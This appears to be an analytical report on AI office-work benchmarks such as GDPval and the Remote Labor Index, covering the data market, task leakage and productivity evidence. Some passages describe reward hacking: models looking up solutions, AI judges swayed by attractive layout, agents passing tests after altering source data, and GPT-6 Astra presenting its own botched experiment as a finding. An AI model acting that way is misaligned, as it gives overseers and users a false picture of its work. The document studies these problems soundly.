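Two of the figures come from reports on the Chinese market. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays Forbes's estimate of spending on US suppliers. People in the industry quoted in 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) say developers also pay for records of real people at work. The article describes the founder of a profitable AI app who was tempted by the prices DeepSeek and other developers offered for such data.

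| Reported | Buyer | Purchase | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | Training environments over the following year | Over $1 billion, under discussion | The Information, via Barber and Denain |
| Jan 2026 | OpenAI | Copies of hundreds of websites | Often about $20,000 per site | Kourabi and Patel |
| July 2026 | Foundation-model developers | Mercor's services in the first half of 2026 | About $559 million | The Information, via 茄子 |
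| Nov 2026 | Six largest Chinese developers | US data-labelling services | About $500 million a year | Forbes, via EconoTimes |
| Nov 2026 | Chinese developers | One record of a user's actions | 1,000–3,000 yuan, or about 10,000 for a complete piece of work | 虎嗅网 |

The sums cover different things and some overlap, so they should not be added together. The Forbes figure, for example, includes ordinary data labelling as well as training environments. The market is still growing. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese developers as customers.

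Cost would not stop a large developer from training on many tasks like those in a benchmark. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A training set as large as GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks, would cost between $264,000 and $2.64 million at those prices. The computing power to train on it would add about $3.2 million, based on an estimate of $2,400 per task from the environment company Mechanize.

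The clearest examples of training aimed at these tests come from research papers:

- Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, call GDPval, APEX-Agents and similar tests "important targets for progress". They had the model GLM-5.2 create 20,000 tasks from public files for 65 O*NET occupations, then trained a smaller model to imitate GLM-5.2's attempts.
- *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes training on 1,465 tasks in ten domains. The researchers treat the 100 public GDP.pdf tasks as a test of the same kind of work, and GDPval as a test of a different kind.
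- *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) presents environments for training work agents and scores the resulting models on 201 of GDPval's 220 public tasks.

These researchers trained on tasks that resemble the tests, which is normal practice and different from training on the test itself. Buying the actual questions would be cheating. 虎嗅网 reports an unconfirmed rumor that some in the industry buy test questions to climb leaderboards.

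### Leaked tasks

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become worse when it is used as a target. A benchmark score is useful because it stands for a much larger body of work. If training raises the score more than it improves the agent's performance on the rest of that work, the score becomes misleading. This can happen when tasks leak, when agents learn habits that please graders, or when they improve only at the kinds of work in the test.

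Tasks can leak into training data most easily when they are public. Anyone can download GDPval's 220 public requests and their files, 100 of DAYJOB's 130 tasks, and all of APEX-Agents, including the experts' reference answers. A model trained on this material might reproduce an answer from memory, or do better on public tasks than on private ones of equal difficulty.

Leading models showed the first of these signs on SWE-bench Verified. In a milder case, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper but still did poorly.

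Most of the improvement on the Remote Labor Index is real, unless much of its private set has leaked. The benchmark keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects in November 2026. Even if these included all ten public projects and all 33 pieces of work that the researchers had originally found online, it would still have completed 56 of the other 197, or 28%, compared with 2.5% for the best agent a year earlier.

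Finley and colleagues' DAYJOB includes a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep the tasks out of their training data. The string works only if developers look for it, and it does not catch a rewritten task. The researchers also ask developers not to use the tasks to choose between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Always picking the version with the highest score inflates the result even if no version has trained on the test. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average.

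DAYJOB has 50 public finance tasks and 30 that Surge AI shares only on request, so comparing scores on the two sets could reveal a leak. However, Finley and colleagues give a single score for all 80. Even separate scores would reveal only a large leak. For a model that passes 23.9% of attempts, like Claude Opus 5.5, the 95% margin of error on the difference between public and private tasks would be between 9 and 19 points, depending on how similar the results of its five attempts at each task are.

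### Learning what graders like

A model may also learn to raise its score without improving its work, which is known as reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment. One described models that look up the solution or find the fix in a later version of the same code. The problem remained a priority even though models' behavior had improved over the previous year.

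Graders of office work can be influenced in subtler ways. For example, *Agent-R²* (2026) describes training a small model on 1,000 office tasks with a language model as the judge. The judge receives documents and slides as images, and spreadsheets as both images and formulas. This lets it reward a clear layout, which readers value, but it might also give weak content higher marks because the page looks attractive. A judge that opened the files and checked the work would be harder to fool, but the researchers found that too slow for training.

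*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* used GPT-5.4 Mini both to calculate rewards during training and to judge the GDPval results. The paper therefore cannot rule out that the model learned habits that GPT-5.4 Mini scores highly but independent experts would not.

*WorkGenesis* (Zhu and colleagues) offers a better comparison because it reports two measures of the same GDPval tasks. Training raised the model's Elo rating from 1,053 to 1,352, enough for judges to prefer its work over the original model's about 85% of the time. Its average rubric score rose only 4 points, from 82.6% to 86.7%. With a quarter of the training data, the Elo rating rose while the rubric score fell slightly.

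This would happen if training had improved the work's appeal more than its substance, but it could also have other causes. Zhu and colleagues think the rubric score dipped because the partly trained model ran out of steps on some tasks. Rubric scores also bunch together near the top. Qwen3.8-Max scores only 1 point higher than GPT-5.5 on the rubrics, yet its Elo rating is 248 points higher. Both measures rely on AI judges, so human experts would need to compare the deliverables to settle the question.

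OpenAI's training for better-designed slides raises the same issue on a larger scale, because a prompt mainly about layout had already improved GPT-5's results on GDPval.

### Improving only the tested work

Training could also make models better at the tested tasks without improving their other work. Scores would then rise quickly in the occupations and file formats that benchmarks cover, and slowly elsewhere.

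The Corecraft experiment gives some evidence against this. Training in the simulated computer shop also raised GLM 4.6's score on a test of retail customer service from 68.7% to 76.1%. More surprisingly, it raised the score on Toolathlon, whose tasks include marking coursework and managing servers, from 18.8% to 25.6%. Programs check the results on Toolathlon, so the gain could not have come from persuading an AI judge. The relative increase was 36%, compared with 45% on new tasks from the shop.

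Much of what the model learned evidently applied beyond computer parts. Mehta and colleagues found that it had become better at carrying out steps in order and applying conditions such as dates. But Surge AI sells environments of this kind and benefits from showing that the skills transfer. Mehta and colleagues also did not train the model on a cheaper or less realistic environment for comparison, so they cannot show that realism caused the improvement.

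The model trained in *WorkGenesis* also improved on a benchmark other than GDPval, with its full-pass rate on APEX-Agents rising from 13.4% to 25.2%. But Zhu and colleagues' main results do not separate occupations in the training set from those outside it. They also used the same harness, Stirrup, for training and testing, so the model may have become better at using Stirrup as well as at doing the jobs. Repeating the training with some occupations left out, then testing in another harness, would show how much each effect contributes.

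### Did the tests cause the training?

Large developers would probably have trained their models on office work without these benchmarks. Businesses pay for AI that can produce a usable spreadsheet, whether or not a benchmark tests for it. The Information reported Anthropic's billion-dollar discussions in the same month that OpenAI released GDPval, so GDPval probably didn't prompt them. OpenAI bought its copies of websites to train and develop ChatGPT agent, a product that operates websites for its users.

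The tests may still influence which improvements developers make first. Developers feature the results prominently in launches, and OpenAI maintains GDPval v2 for its own use. A public ranking is also a convenient way to check whether training has worked, particularly for a small research group with no customers to ask. *WorkGenesis* explicitly targeted the tests.

Tests and training could also resemble each other because both need work that is easy to grade. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that developers "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". A program can check whether a pivot table is correct, so pivot tables suit benchmarks and training environments equally well. Customers might also pay for advice to a nervous client, but it is hard to grade and so doesn't suit either use.

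Comparing public with private tasks would help to detect leaks. The private tasks may be harder, so the useful comparison is between the gains of successive models:

extra public gain = (new public score − old public score) − (new private score − old private score)

If scores rose from 24% to 44% on public tasks and from 20% to 30% on private ones, the gain on public tasks would be 10 points larger. OpenAI could make this comparison with GDPval, because it never published 1,100 of the tasks. The comparison would be most reliable for competitors' models, since OpenAI's staff have access to the private tasks.

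That comparison would not show whether developers train for tests or for customers, because either could lead a developer to target accounting. Untested occupations would be more informative. If benchmarks direct training, models should have improved more slowly in the 13 fields that Sun and colleagues found missing from earlier benchmarks. But customer demand could also explain slower progress there, because benchmark makers may have ignored those fields for the same reason customers did.

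GDPval's limit of five occupations per sector allows a fairer comparison. The sixth-largest occupation by wages is often likely to be nearly as valuable to customers as the fifth, but it is not in the test. If models have improved more at the fifth than at the sixth since September 2025, customer demand would not explain the difference well. Researchers would have at most eight such pairs, one for each sector except retail, so they would need many tasks for each. Equal progress would also be hard to interpret, since training a model to do one office job may make it better at another.

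## Whether scores predict use and productivity

In autumn 2025, two tests of paid digital work gave very different results. On GDPval, released in September, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals' work. On the Remote Labor Index, released a month later, the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects. An employer could have drawn opposite conclusions from these scores about how much office work AI was ready to do. Usage records, trials inside companies and productivity studies are better evidence of what agents do for a business. They mostly show heavy use and real gains, though smaller than the higher scores suggest.

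### Why the two scores differed

GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval but 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap. The treatment of ties doesn't explain it either, because both benchmarks count work that matches the human's in quality as a success.

Task length probably explains little of the difference in agents' scores between these benchmarks. Brand and Burnham put the average task at 7 hours of human work in GDPval and 29 in the Remote Labor Index. However, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Tasks in APEX-Agents take only about 2 hours, yet in February 2026 the best score there was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. This comparison is rough because the three tests use different grading methods, but it is hard to reconcile with length being the main factor.

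The kind of file a task requires affects scores more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The Remote Labor Index leaves out content writing and mostly requires 3D models, video, audio and visual design, which AI models are worse at producing. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They take the high scores on GDPval as a sign that AI can assist workers, which is a weaker claim than saying it can finish whole projects.

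Both of these tests give the agent a complete brief and only the files it needs, so differences in context explain little of the gap between them. Agents in a workplace must gather the context themselves, which helps explain why they do worse there than on either test.

The effect of the acceptance standard is harder to judge. A GDPval grader decides which deliverable is better, while a Remote Labor Index grader also decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. That extra condition should lower scores, but acceptable work can also lose in GDPval. Experts rated about 48% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as acceptable. Measuring the effect would require the same graders to apply both standards to the same deliverables.

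### The gap in 2026

The gap first widened and then narrowed.

| Date | Best reported GDPval score, with ties | Best Remote Labor Index score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) | 45 |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70 |
| July 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 69 |
| November 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 44 |

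The difference between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores was largest for GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Its GDPval score would have badly misled anyone using it to choose a model for design work.

The November gap is probably too small, because the GDPval score is from April. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.5 on GDPval, and scores on GDPval v2 are not comparable with those on the original test. Some narrowing was also inevitable, because GPT-5.5 had only 15 points left to gain on GDPval, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had 84 left in July. The scores can therefore converge without the tests becoming better at predicting the same thing.

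GDPval may also have become slightly easier with age. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of its tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

### Benchmark gains and business use

OpenAI's December 2026 study, *The demand for frontier intelligence*, compares GDPval scores with its customers' behaviour. It covers business users between 20 April and 22 November, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Weekly requests to frontier models (OpenAI's large reasoning models) rose 3.5-fold per active user. All requests rose 1.4-fold, so the frontier models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold.

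OpenAI then grouped GDPval's tasks by department, such as engineering or marketing, and calculated how much GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5 in each. It compared these gains with the proportional growth in each department's share of requests to frontier models. Across 19 departments, the correlation was 0.34.

The square of 0.34 is 0.116, so GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth between departments. Other factors and chance account for the remaining 88%. OpenAI gives no margin of error, but a standard method, Fisher's transformation, provides a rough one. For a correlation r across n independent departments:

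z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

Here z is 0.354 and the standard error is 0.25. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.136 to 0.844, which corresponds to correlations from −0.14 to 0.69. The data are compatible with a strong relationship or with none. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would appear about 15% of the time. The true uncertainty may be greater, because departments in the same firm often share a budget and a software contract.

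The true correlation could also be stronger than 0.34. If OpenAI used only the 220 public tasks, each department had about 12 on average, so luck would have affected the measured gains considerably. Such random error tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

A correlation could also appear even if no employee responded to the latest improvement, because proportional growth is easier from a low starting point. Going from 5% to 10% doubles a department's share, while going from 40% to 50% increases it by a quarter. If earlier models were weak at a department's work, its staff would have had little reason to use them, and GPT-5.6 would have had more room to improve.

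More requests don't necessarily mean more work gets done. An employee who asks a model to redo a faulty spreadsheet three times has made four requests for one spreadsheet. A better model might need only one request, so an improvement could reduce usage. The study also covers only use of OpenAI's models, so it can't show whether a department did more of its work with a competitor's.

OpenAI wrote GDPval and controls the usage data. It also sells the models, so it benefits from evidence that higher scores lead to more demand. But the correlation it published is modest, and it acknowledged that benchmarks leave out much of what drives usage. The result is a reasonable start, but outside researchers would need the figures for each department to check it.

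### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested more directly whether models could do its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the organisation in November. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index of general capability.

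An October round with earlier models gives an idea of what meeting the standard involves. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help.

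Epoch graded the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch would have rejected every one of their deliverables or sent it back for revision.

Models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

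The results are consistent with earlier forecasts by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho. At the beginning of 2026, he tried to have AI models do three of his own work tasks, and they failed all three. *How close is AI to taking my job?* gives his forecasts for two of the tasks. He put the chance that an AI would rebuild an interactive economic model on its first try at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. For an article good enough to publish, he put the chance at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by about the end of 2028.

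Eleven tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Even if a model failed all 11, the true share of similar tasks it could complete might be as high as 24%. Epoch also does unusual work, and the people who set its standard may be more demanding than a typical client. An employee's first draft might not meet every criterion either.

The choice of tasks also lowered the score. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch had kept the task and it had received full marks, an average of 65% would have risen to about 68%, assuming all tasks counted equally. If a test drops tasks as soon as AI can do them, models will always fall short on it, even as they take over more of the job.

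### AI companies' own staff

AI companies are useful to study because their employees have the newest models and know how to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete internal research tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The median public GDPval task takes a professional 5 hours, and GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons. On OpenAI's own research tasks of about that length, newer agents succeeded 35% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, since AI research is harder than much office work and completing a task is different from being preferred by a grader. But the 50-point gap suggests that a GDPval score is a poor estimate of how often an agent can finish a real task without help. Agents also did much better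 on some kinds of task than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends exaggerate progress. He mainly criticises a widely used chart by the evaluation group METR, which tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete. He calculates that between June and October, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the chart's trend implied. He attributes the gap to the need for automatic scoring, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. The argument is plausible, but it relies on data from two companies and only a few months of OpenAI's results. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled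 in seven months.

Agents can also be valuable even when they fail half the time. The median OpenAI researcher's usage in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These trades are hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers find the agents very useful.

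Anthropic has published figures on output as well as use. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports the following changes between December 2025 and May 2026:

| Output per employee | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes per engineer | 5.1-fold |
| Data queries per scientist | 3.1-fold |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1-fold |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7-fold |
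| Hires per recruiter | 1.4-fold |
| Invoices processed per accounts employee | 1.4-fold |

The largest increases are in things AI can easily produce more of, such as code changes and data queries. A fivefold rise in code changes doesn't mean five times as much useful software, because engineers may split their work into smaller pieces or write code they would previously have considered unnecessary. Invoices and hires, which are closer to finished results, rose by 40%. That would still be a remarkable gain in five months, but Anthropic was growing fast, and a salesperson can close more deals simply because more customers want the product.

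Anthropic also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that adopters' code output rose sharply. But the engineers chose whether to adopt, so adopters may have been working on projects that suited agents, or may have been about to write more code anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem.

### Trials and official records

METR has produced some of the best randomised evidence on software work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. This gap is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own time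 savings.

METR's later trial, described in February 2026, had a more favourable result. Developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered this weak evidence, mainly because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the true saving was larger. This problem will be hard to avoid in future trials, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

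For office documents, the closest match to GDPval is a six-month randomized trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with over 6,000 workers at 56 firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that workers who used it completed documents 12% faster and spent half an hour less per week reading email. Nearly 40% of those with access used it regularly. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment makes the result more credible than a comparison of volunteers.

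Official records show even smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to administrative data on their pay and hours. AI users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. The study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. However, pay and hours don't measure output directly, and workers may have used the saved time for other tasks.

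The Danish data end in 2024, and the tools in the Copilot trial and METR's first trial were far weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the low figures are poor estimates of what today's agents can do. But more recent national data don't show a clear jump in productivity either. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that gain comes from investment in AI and would appear even if AI didn't help anyone work faster.

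### Invalid tests, slow adoption and review costs

A model can score well without having much effect on productivity if the test is a poor guide to real work, if few people use the model for suitable tasks, or if checking its output takes up most of the time saved. A simple formula shows how the three combine:

share of working time saved = share of work that suits AI × share of that work on which people use it × time saved per task after review

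Suppose a quarter of a firm's working time goes to tasks like those in GDPval, and employees use AI on 40% of them. With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, GDPval's cost model estimates a saving of 57% per task after review and repair. The firm would save 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 5.7% of its working time. If the real success rate were 35%, as on OpenAI's own tasks of four to eight hours, the saving per task would fall to 7% and the firm would save only 0.7%. If employees used AI on every suitable task, the firm would save 14% in the first case and 1.7% in the second.

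Sun and colleagues argue that the lack of economic impact is largely an evaluation problem, because common benchmarks don't measure sustained performance on valuable work. Epoch's results support the part of this argument that concerns test scores. Epoch wanted the models to succeed and gave them the context a new employee would get, so slow adoption can't explain why they failed. A better test would correct the forecast, but it would make a firm more productive only if developers used it to improve their models, as Sun and colleagues hope they will.

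Slow adoption is a better explanation for the weak national figures than for the results inside AI companies. In the Copilot trial, most workers with free access didn't use the tool regularly. Firms also have to reorganise work before they can benefit. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* points out that a job consists of several tasks. A professor teaches, does research and supports students, so an AI that takes over one of these changes the job without replacing the professor. If slow adoption is the cause, productivity should rise as firms adapt, even if models stop improving. OpenAI's usage data suggest that adoption is rising quickly among its business customers, so if this explanation is right, their output should soon rise too.

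Even where adoption is high, the need to review AI work limits the gains, as GDPval's cost model illustrates. Workers can also pass poor AI output on to colleagues, who then have to deal with it. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, cites a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford researchers in which 40% of 1,150 US workers said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work of little use, in the previous month. The sender may have saved time, so a study that measured only the sender's speed would count this as a productivity gain.

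Brand and Burnham expect checking and delegation to take up a growing share of workers' time as AI does more of the production. How much time they take depends on the work. *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the findings of an economics paper from its data, which would have taken a person many hours. The author spot-checked the results and had a second model repeat the analysis, which was enough because the original findings were available for comparison. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch had no published answer, and finding the mistake required someone who understood the set-up well enough to ask why 22% of the runs were empty.

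## Which work the tests count and which they omit

A benchmark score is evidence only about the kinds of work in the test. Agent benchmarks as a group still concentrate on programming. Tests built from occupational statistics cover far more jobs, but they favour well-paid work that one person can finish at a computer and leave out unpaid work.

### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET. They sampled 10,288 of the tasks and used a language model to assign each one to O*NET's job families and work activities. Human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the assignments they checked. Most large benchmarks contributed only 300 tasks each, so the results reflect the mix of benchmarks more than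 the number of tasks in each.

Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues put it at only 7.6% of US employment. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites the study by Wang and colleagues as showing that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics like maths and coding, but puts the related occupations at 3.5% of US jobs. The two employment figures conflict, but with either one, benchmarks over-represent this work at least fivefold.

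Other kinds of desk work get very little attention:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks neglect management, which is among the job families with the highest total pay, as well as low-paid personal care, so pay does not explain which work they cover. Wang and colleagues say the imbalance arises because researchers prefer tasks with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check. They also give the best defence of the focus on code, which is that people use software in almost every field, so better programming could speed up other work.

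The tasks also concentrate on two of O*NET's 41 work activities, getting information and working with computers, while dealing with other people is nearly absent. Wang and colleagues stress that the two activities account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighted by their importance in each job, but these shares are not unusually low, since the average across 41 activities is 2.4%. The lack of personal interaction is a more important gap because most jobs involve it.

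Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 public benchmarks, including ordinary question-and-answer tests, into the same 41 activities. Seventeen activities, all physical or managerial, had no benchmark, compared with six in Wang and colleagues' smaller set. The counts probably differ because Hudson classified each benchmark by what it mainly measures, while Wang and colleagues counted every activity that a task involved.

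### How far occupational tests broadened the field

GDPval is the clearest improvement. The table lists how many job families and activities several tests cover, converted from the percentages in Wang and colleagues' study.

| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Job families covered (of 23) | Work activities covered (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 7 | 23 |
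| Remote Labor Index | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| SWE-bench | 300 | 3 | 7 |
| SWE-Lancer | 198 | 2 | 5 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 10,288 | 13 | 35 |

GDPval alone reaches 11 of the 13 job families that the 43 benchmarks cover together. Its breadth comes from choosing tasks by occupation rather than from pricing them, since SWE-Lancer uses real prices and is narrower than SWE-bench. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, also covers 11 families without wage data, although it involves fewer activities. The Remote Labor Index would probably show broader coverage if outsiders could examine its private projects.

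A benchmark can cover many families with few tasks in each, because a single task is enough to count a family as covered. Wang and colleagues also measured how many distinct steps the tasks in each field require, and found few or no complex tasks in most fields outside computing, business and office work.

Two projects from 2026 gave up some realism to cover many more occupations. Wan and colleagues had language models play workers and write requests for all 1,016 occupations. They estimate that these requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with over $500,000 for GDPval's tasks. But they acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are of higher quality, because they require tools and finished deliverables, whereas the requests test a chatbot's replies. They have reported results for only a sample of the activities.

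*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tests professional knowledge instead of work. Its 480 questions cover 116 occupations and are based on documents from regulators, licensing bodies and professional societies. One question asks what limit a vet should keep to for anaesthetic gas in the air. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, answering 62.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The leading models scored around 78–80% on questions for healthcare practitioners, but only 44–46% on those for installation, maintenance and repair.

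GPT-5.4 scored zero on the questions for actuaries, sheet metal workers and fish and game wardens. Each occupation had about four questions, so these zeros are weak evidence about any single job. The gap between larger groups of occupations is more reliable. A test of desk jobs alone would have missed the poor results in repair work.

The omissions probably matter less when a buyer only wants to find the best model. Krishnan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between their scores and GDPval's, and Wan and colleagues found that models ranked in a similar order across most work activities. A narrow test could therefore often identify the best model, but it could not show whether that model is good enough for a job the test leaves out.

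### What selection by wage bill does

Suppose 100,000 credit analysts and 100,000 school clerks each work 2,000 hours a year, with analysts earning $60 an hour and clerks $15. Both groups work the same number of hours, but the analysts' wage bill, or total pay, is $12 billion and the clerks' is $3 billion.

Now suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of the analysts' tasks and 30% of the clerks'. The overall score depends on how the test treats the two occupations:

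| Rule | Weight of analysts | Weight of clerks | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by hours worked | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weight by wage bill | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Include only the larger wage bill | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The third rule has the strongest effect because it removes the clerks' work from the test. At their current pay, the clerks would displace the analysts only if there were more than 400,000 of them. GDPval uses a version of this rule within each sector.

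Choosing occupations within sectors softens the effect of the wage rule. GDPval includes concierges despite their small wage bill because it compares them only with other occupations in real estate. An occupation with several times that wage bill could be left out if its sector has many large professions. Some low-paid work, including much personal care, would be missing even without the wage rule because it is physical, and GDPval requires most of an occupation's tasks to be digital.

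Krishnan and colleagues found that weighting by wage bill did not significantly change the ranking of models. This is reassuring, but it only partly tests wage weighting. They had already distributed their questions among broad occupational groups according to wages, so even the unweighted score partly reflected pay.

A wage bill is only a rough measure of economic contribution. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the value of AI systems' work with the energy they use, prices tasks the same way as GDPval. The paper acknowledges that the result is not a measurement of GDP and suggests checking the figures against independent experts' valuations.

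Developers can avoid ranking work by pay. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) identifies skills that many computer-using occupations share and creates tasks for each skill. By its count, the tasks represent occupations with 70–95% of the workers who use each skill. This method gives an hour of a clerk's work the same weight as an hour of an analyst's. But it assumes that a skill such as writing transfers well between jobs, which is doubtful if one job involves contracts and the other letters to parents.

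### The missing parts of a tested job

Even a nurse or accountant whose occupation is in GDPval would find much of their work missing. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude manual and physical tasks. They also exclude tasks that involve:

- extensive tacit knowledge, which people learn through experience and find hard to write down
- access to information that identifies individuals
- proprietary software
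- communication between people

The public set covers 14% of the O*NET tasks for these occupations. This figure counts task descriptions, not working hours, so the share of working time covered could be higher or lower. The 1,100 unpublished tasks probably add some coverage.

Two of these excluded conditions strongly affect whether people can use AI at work. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot and recorded what prevented them from saving time. Apart from a chatbot's inherent limits, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems. A model could therefore write an excellent care plan in GDPval but be of little use to a hospital that can't give it patient records. The simulated workers were language models, so evidence from real workplaces would be stronger.

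Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, object that a benchmark can be named after a whole profession but test only a small part of it. They want benchmark makers to state which activity a test represents, the conditions it is done under, what the worker must deliver, and which part of that the score covers. They accept that a grant manager's task in GDPval, for example, can end before sign-off and filing, as long as nobody claims that the score covers the whole process.

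Hua and colleagues consider it a fault when a benchmark's tests don't check something the task requires. They examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, and found 13 in which an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. In one task, the agent must write a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check things like whether the script runs and whether the uploaded file has some content, but none checks that the file contains the right users. Adding one check caught three faulty scripts that had passed all six tests.

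### JobBench and the work people want to delegate

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) selects tasks based partly on what workers say they would like AI to do. The researchers argue that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and similar tests are "telling a replacement story" because they measure which valuable work an agent can produce on its own. The researchers want developers to build agents that take over the duties workers would rather hand off, leaving people to do the rest.

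The preferences come from WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to automate duties from their own occupations. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average above 3, ranked them by total wages, and then looked for duties that also scored above 3 and that a computer-based test could grade. This gave 35 occupations and 130 tasks, with half the tasks in a main set and half in an easier one.

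Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against source material. In a GDPval task, the agent edits a story using a prepared packet of sources. A JobBench task requires the agent to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits and prepare material for publication.

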